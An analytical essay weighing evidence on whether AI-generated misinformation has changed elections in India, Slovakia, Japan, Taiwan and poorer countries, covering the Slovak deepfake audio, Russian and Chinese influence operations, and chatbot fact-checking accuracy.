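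Parties elsewhere in South Asia have adopted AI in similar ways. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Artificial Intelligence and the Escalation of Political Manipulation in South Asia* describes videos that made supporters of Bangladesh's Jamaat-e-Islami look more diverse than they were. It concludes that AI intensifies familiar tactics more than it creates new ones. It also reports, without giving a source, that 75% of Indians have seen deepfakes. Even if that is right, AI-made content could still be a very small share of the total. If 1% of viral items are AI-generated, a person who sees 140 of them has about a 75% chance of seeing at least one.

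The evidence from India therefore supports the amplification prediction about who adopts AI and the replacement prediction about how much difference it makes to the total. All these studies measured use, not whether Indians believed more falsehoods as a result.

### Slovakia: a fake recording two days before the vote

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation had never happened. Šimečka's party then lost to Smer, led by Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Commentators asked whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time.

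*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traces how the recording spread. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, shared it on Telegram just after noon. About three hours later, Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook.

| Where people saw it | Views |
|---|---|
| Marček's Facebook posts | about 50,000 |
| One Instagram post | about 30,000 |
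| Harabin's Telegram channel | over 13,000 |
| Fact-checker's estimate of the total | over 100,000 |

About three million people voted, and Smer won by 23% to 18%, a lead of roughly 150,000 votes. Each voter who switched from Šimečka's party to Fico's would have changed the gap by two votes, so the recording would have had to switch 75,000 voters to create that lead. That is three in four of 100,000 viewers, even if every view came from a different voter. The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023) quotes an expert who thought that hundreds of thousands had heard the recording. With 300,000 listeners, it would still have had to switch one in four, and many of them heard it on channels that already supported Fico.

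The main evidence for a large effect was that Šimečka's party had led in the exit polls, but the gap between those polls and the result points to a problem with the polls. Exit polls question people who have just voted, so anyone who had changed their mind because of the recording should have reported their new choice. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, suggest that distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters.

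Progressive Slovakia's vice-president told The Times that the party's analysis found it had become better at winning over undecided voters in the last days of the campaign. This finding is more credible because a losing party has some reason to blame a fake for its defeat. The recording may instead have brought the party's opponents out to vote, as a Slovak fact-checker suggested. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* asserts that it did, but calls its analysis speculative. To explain the defeat by mobilisation alone, the recording would have had to produce all 150,000 votes, which is more than the lower estimate of its views. A smaller effect is quite possible, but nobody has measured one.

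Slovakia fits the amplification prediction in one respect, because the fake recording depended on people with an audience to spread it, and pro-Kremlin politicians did so. Websites and social media accounts had pushed pro-Kremlin stories in Slovak since at least 2010, so the small number of Slovak speakers had not kept misinformation out. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. The recording matched what these people already suspected, which may have made it easy to believe but left few opinions to change.

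The police issued a warning about an hour after Marček's post, and the news agency AFP published a fact-check that evening. Quick corrections help less if the people who believe a fake also distrust the police and the press. The case shows how a network can spread AI-made content, but it reveals little about what language models add, because the recording was cloned speech.

### Japan: new attempts, unknown audiences

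Japan looks like a good place to test what happens when language models make it easier to write propaganda in a foreign language. Few foreign propagandists write convincing Japanese, and experts long thought that foreign campaigns there were limited in scale and influence. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Disinformation in Japan and how to deal with it* suggested that this was because the main parties differ little on policy and people trust the media. About two-thirds of both liberals and conservatives trusted the media. Trust was lower among people under 39 (56%) than among those over 60 (81%).

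Other habits in Japan offered less protection against misinformation. Only 26% of Japanese respondents said they tried to verify information they doubted, compared with 50% of Americans. Japan also had its own falsehoods. During the 2018 election for governor of Okinawa, an anonymous website attacking the candidate Denny Tamaki reached the top of the search results for a time. The *Okinawa Times* collected 65 doubtful claims but covered only two in print, partly because checking them took so much work.

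Foreign activity then became more visible. *Japan's Upper House Election Reveals how Russian Influence Operations Infecting AI* describes the response to a news article about Russian influence operations that Ichihara shared on X before the upper house election of July 2025. Ichihara had fewer than 5,000 followers, but the post drew 533 comments and quote posts. Ichihara traced 218 of them (41%) to 94 accounts that appeared to be part of a pro-Russian network because several known propaganda accounts followed them. Such links don't prove that Russia controlled the accounts or that a model wrote the replies. A post about Russian propaganda is also likely to attract these accounts, so the 41% is weak evidence of what Japanese voters normally saw.

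The Pravda network's Japanese site, Pravda Nihon, was reposting as many as 250 items a day by then. Translation on that scale would have been expensive before language models. The site is hard for people to use, and Ichihara thinks its real audience is chatbots. The number of articles doesn't show whether chatbots repeat them to Japanese users.

The best-known operation targeted Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister in October 2025. That month a Chinese law enforcement official asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit her, according to Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi*. ChatGPT refused. Weeks later, prompts from the same account suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway, CyberScoop reports.

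The wider operation, which also targeted Chinese dissidents abroad, involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, according to OpenAI's report as cited by Taiwan News. OpenAI's lead investigator called such operations "resource intensive" in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). An operation with hundreds of employees is a poor example of AI making propaganda cheap. Its size also doesn't indicate how many people in Japan saw the posts or thought worse of Takaichi afterwards.

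The most serious domestic allegation is against Takaichi's own campaign. Xinhua's *Japanese PM Takaichi submits statement over smear video scandal* (2026) reports the magazine *Shukan Bunshun*'s claim that her campaign team used AI to make and spread many videos smearing rivals. Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in the story, but News On Japan's *Controversy Erupts Over Prime Minister Takaichi’s Alleged Smear Video* also reports the magazine's allegations about the videos. Takaichi's camp denies them. Her secretary acknowledged a brief online meeting with the man who allegedly made the videos, but denied asking for any. If the allegations are true, a language barrier had little to do with the case, because a Japanese campaign would not have faced one.

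Japan's government is expanding its intelligence work in response to foreign influence, according to Ziegler's *Japan baut seine Geheimdienste gegen ausländische Einflussnahme aus* (2026). *Japan's Vulnerability to Information Operations in the AI Era* (2026), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, raises the separate problem that official statements may not reach generative AI. If chatbots can't find the government's account of an event, they may give a foreign account instead.

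Japan fits the cost-barrier prediction on supply, since foreign material in Japanese has increased from a low base. Other possible explanations for the increase include political tension with China and more attention from researchers. The prediction also requires Japanese people to read the new material, and there is no good evidence yet that many do.

Ichihara argues that Russian interference has helped elect Russia-friendly candidates only in countries where pro-Russian politicians were already prominent, such as Georgia and Romania. This pattern is not strong evidence for amplification. Pro-Russian candidates can hardly win in countries without significant pro-Russian politicians, so the same pattern would appear even if the interference had no effect.

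### Taiwan: heavy pressure and strong defences

Taiwan has faced foreign information operations for years and has built an unusually dense network of fact-checkers, civic technologists and officials to deal with them. This network didn't always react quickly. In 2018 a typhoon stranded about 8,000 people at Kansai airport in Japan, and a false story spread that buses from the Chinese consulate had rescued Chinese citizens first. Taiwan's representative in Osaka died by suicide amid the criticism that followed. The Taiwan FactCheck Center took 15 days to debunk the story, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics. The centre, originally a temporary project, then became permanent.

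*Generative Propaganda* interviewed 35 people in Taiwan around the January 2024 election and 37 in India after its election that year. Only those in Taiwan reported activity by foreign states. This difference affects which defences work, because the legal and reputational risks that restrained Indian creators hardly affect foreign operators. Taiwan's law against sharing deepfakes of candidates, for example, can't deter someone who works abroad through disposable accounts.

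The Taiwanese interviewees had expected deepfakes, but they worried more about the volume of content. After a government alert mistakenly described a satellite launch as a missile, large numbers of slightly different AI-written posts appeared. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, compared such floods to an attack that overloads a website. There is some experimental evidence that this method works, since people are more likely to mistake varied posts for a real consensus than identical ones.

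Language models also eliminated the conversion mistakes that investigators had used to identify mainland Chinese operators, who had to change the simplified characters used in China to the traditional ones used in Taiwan. The founder of one Taiwanese forum noticed suspicious accounts that argued with Taiwanese users in Chinese and also argued about American politics in fluent English.

Fact-checkers could still identify some fakes without detecting signs of AI. When a video showed an American politician endorsing a Taiwanese party, the head of the Taiwan FactCheck Center recognised it as fake because a real endorsement would have made news around the world. This method works for famous people whom many reporters follow. It wouldn't work for a fake resignation by a small-town mayor, because a real one might not make the news either.

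Taiwan fits the amplification prediction in that an established foreign operation gained new tools. Strong institutions did not stop the attempts, though they may have limited the damage. The interviews recorded what professional investigators noticed, not what voters believed, so they can't show whether this happened.

### Where reliable information is scarce

In many poorer countries, the institutions that could correct a falsehood are weak for reasons unrelated to AI. *Information Disorder and Resilience in the Global South* (Ncube, Wasserman and Seward) reports that companies like Google and Meta take 60% to 80% of digital advertising money in Latin America, which leaves less for newsrooms. In Brazil, only 39% of people say they trust the media. Across Africa, platforms invest little in moderation in local languages. Governments in Nigeria, Kenya and Tanzania have used vague laws against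 "fake news" to silence journalists, so laws that are supposed to reduce misinformation can remove people who would have corrected it.

AI could also do more good in such places, as Simon, Altay and Mercier suggested. Even an imperfect chatbot can reduce errors where misinformation is common, though it can increase them where misinformation is rare. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, chatbots answered 79% of news questions in Hindi correctly. If a chatbot judged forwarded messages with the same accuracy, and a quarter of those messages were false, someone who believed every message would be wrong about 25% of them, while someone who followed the chatbot would be wrong about 21%. If only 5% of the messages were false, someone who believed them all would be wrong about 5%, while someone who followed the chatbot would still be wrong about 21%.

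The example assumes that the chatbot is equally accurate in every message and that people believe everything they receive. Chatbots actually do worst on subjects with little reliable coverage, which are also the subjects people most need help with, and most people doubt some of what they receive.

There are few actual examples of benefit. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate points to Pakistan, where the authorities jailed the former prime minister Imran Khan in August 2023. During the 2024 election campaign, his party delivered messages in an AI version of his voice, which let voters hear from him despite his imprisonment. The messages made political competition somewhat less unequal, but the example doesn't show that voters became better informed. Garimella suggests that AI could produce health information in the languages of rural India, but did not test this.

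Evidence about misinformation's effects is missing almost everywhere outside wealthy democracies. Most of the research on India, Indonesia, Colombia and the African countries describes what circulates, who makes it or how well chatbots answer questions. Automated tools can't easily provide the missing evidence. In Nemani and Garimella's tests on Indian WhatsApp messages, models recognised political content fairly well but were unreliable at identifying misleading claims, so people still have to read the messages.

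Data donation could provide a before-and-after comparison, because researchers already have viral messages from Uttar Pradesh for 2023 and 2024. They could collect a new sample there and count the AI-made messages and the false ones. If the AI-made share had risen while the share of false messages stayed the same, that would support replacement. If people were receiving more false messages, mainly through groups that had already spread them, that would support amplification. Researchers could also survey the same volunteers to find out whether they believed what they received.
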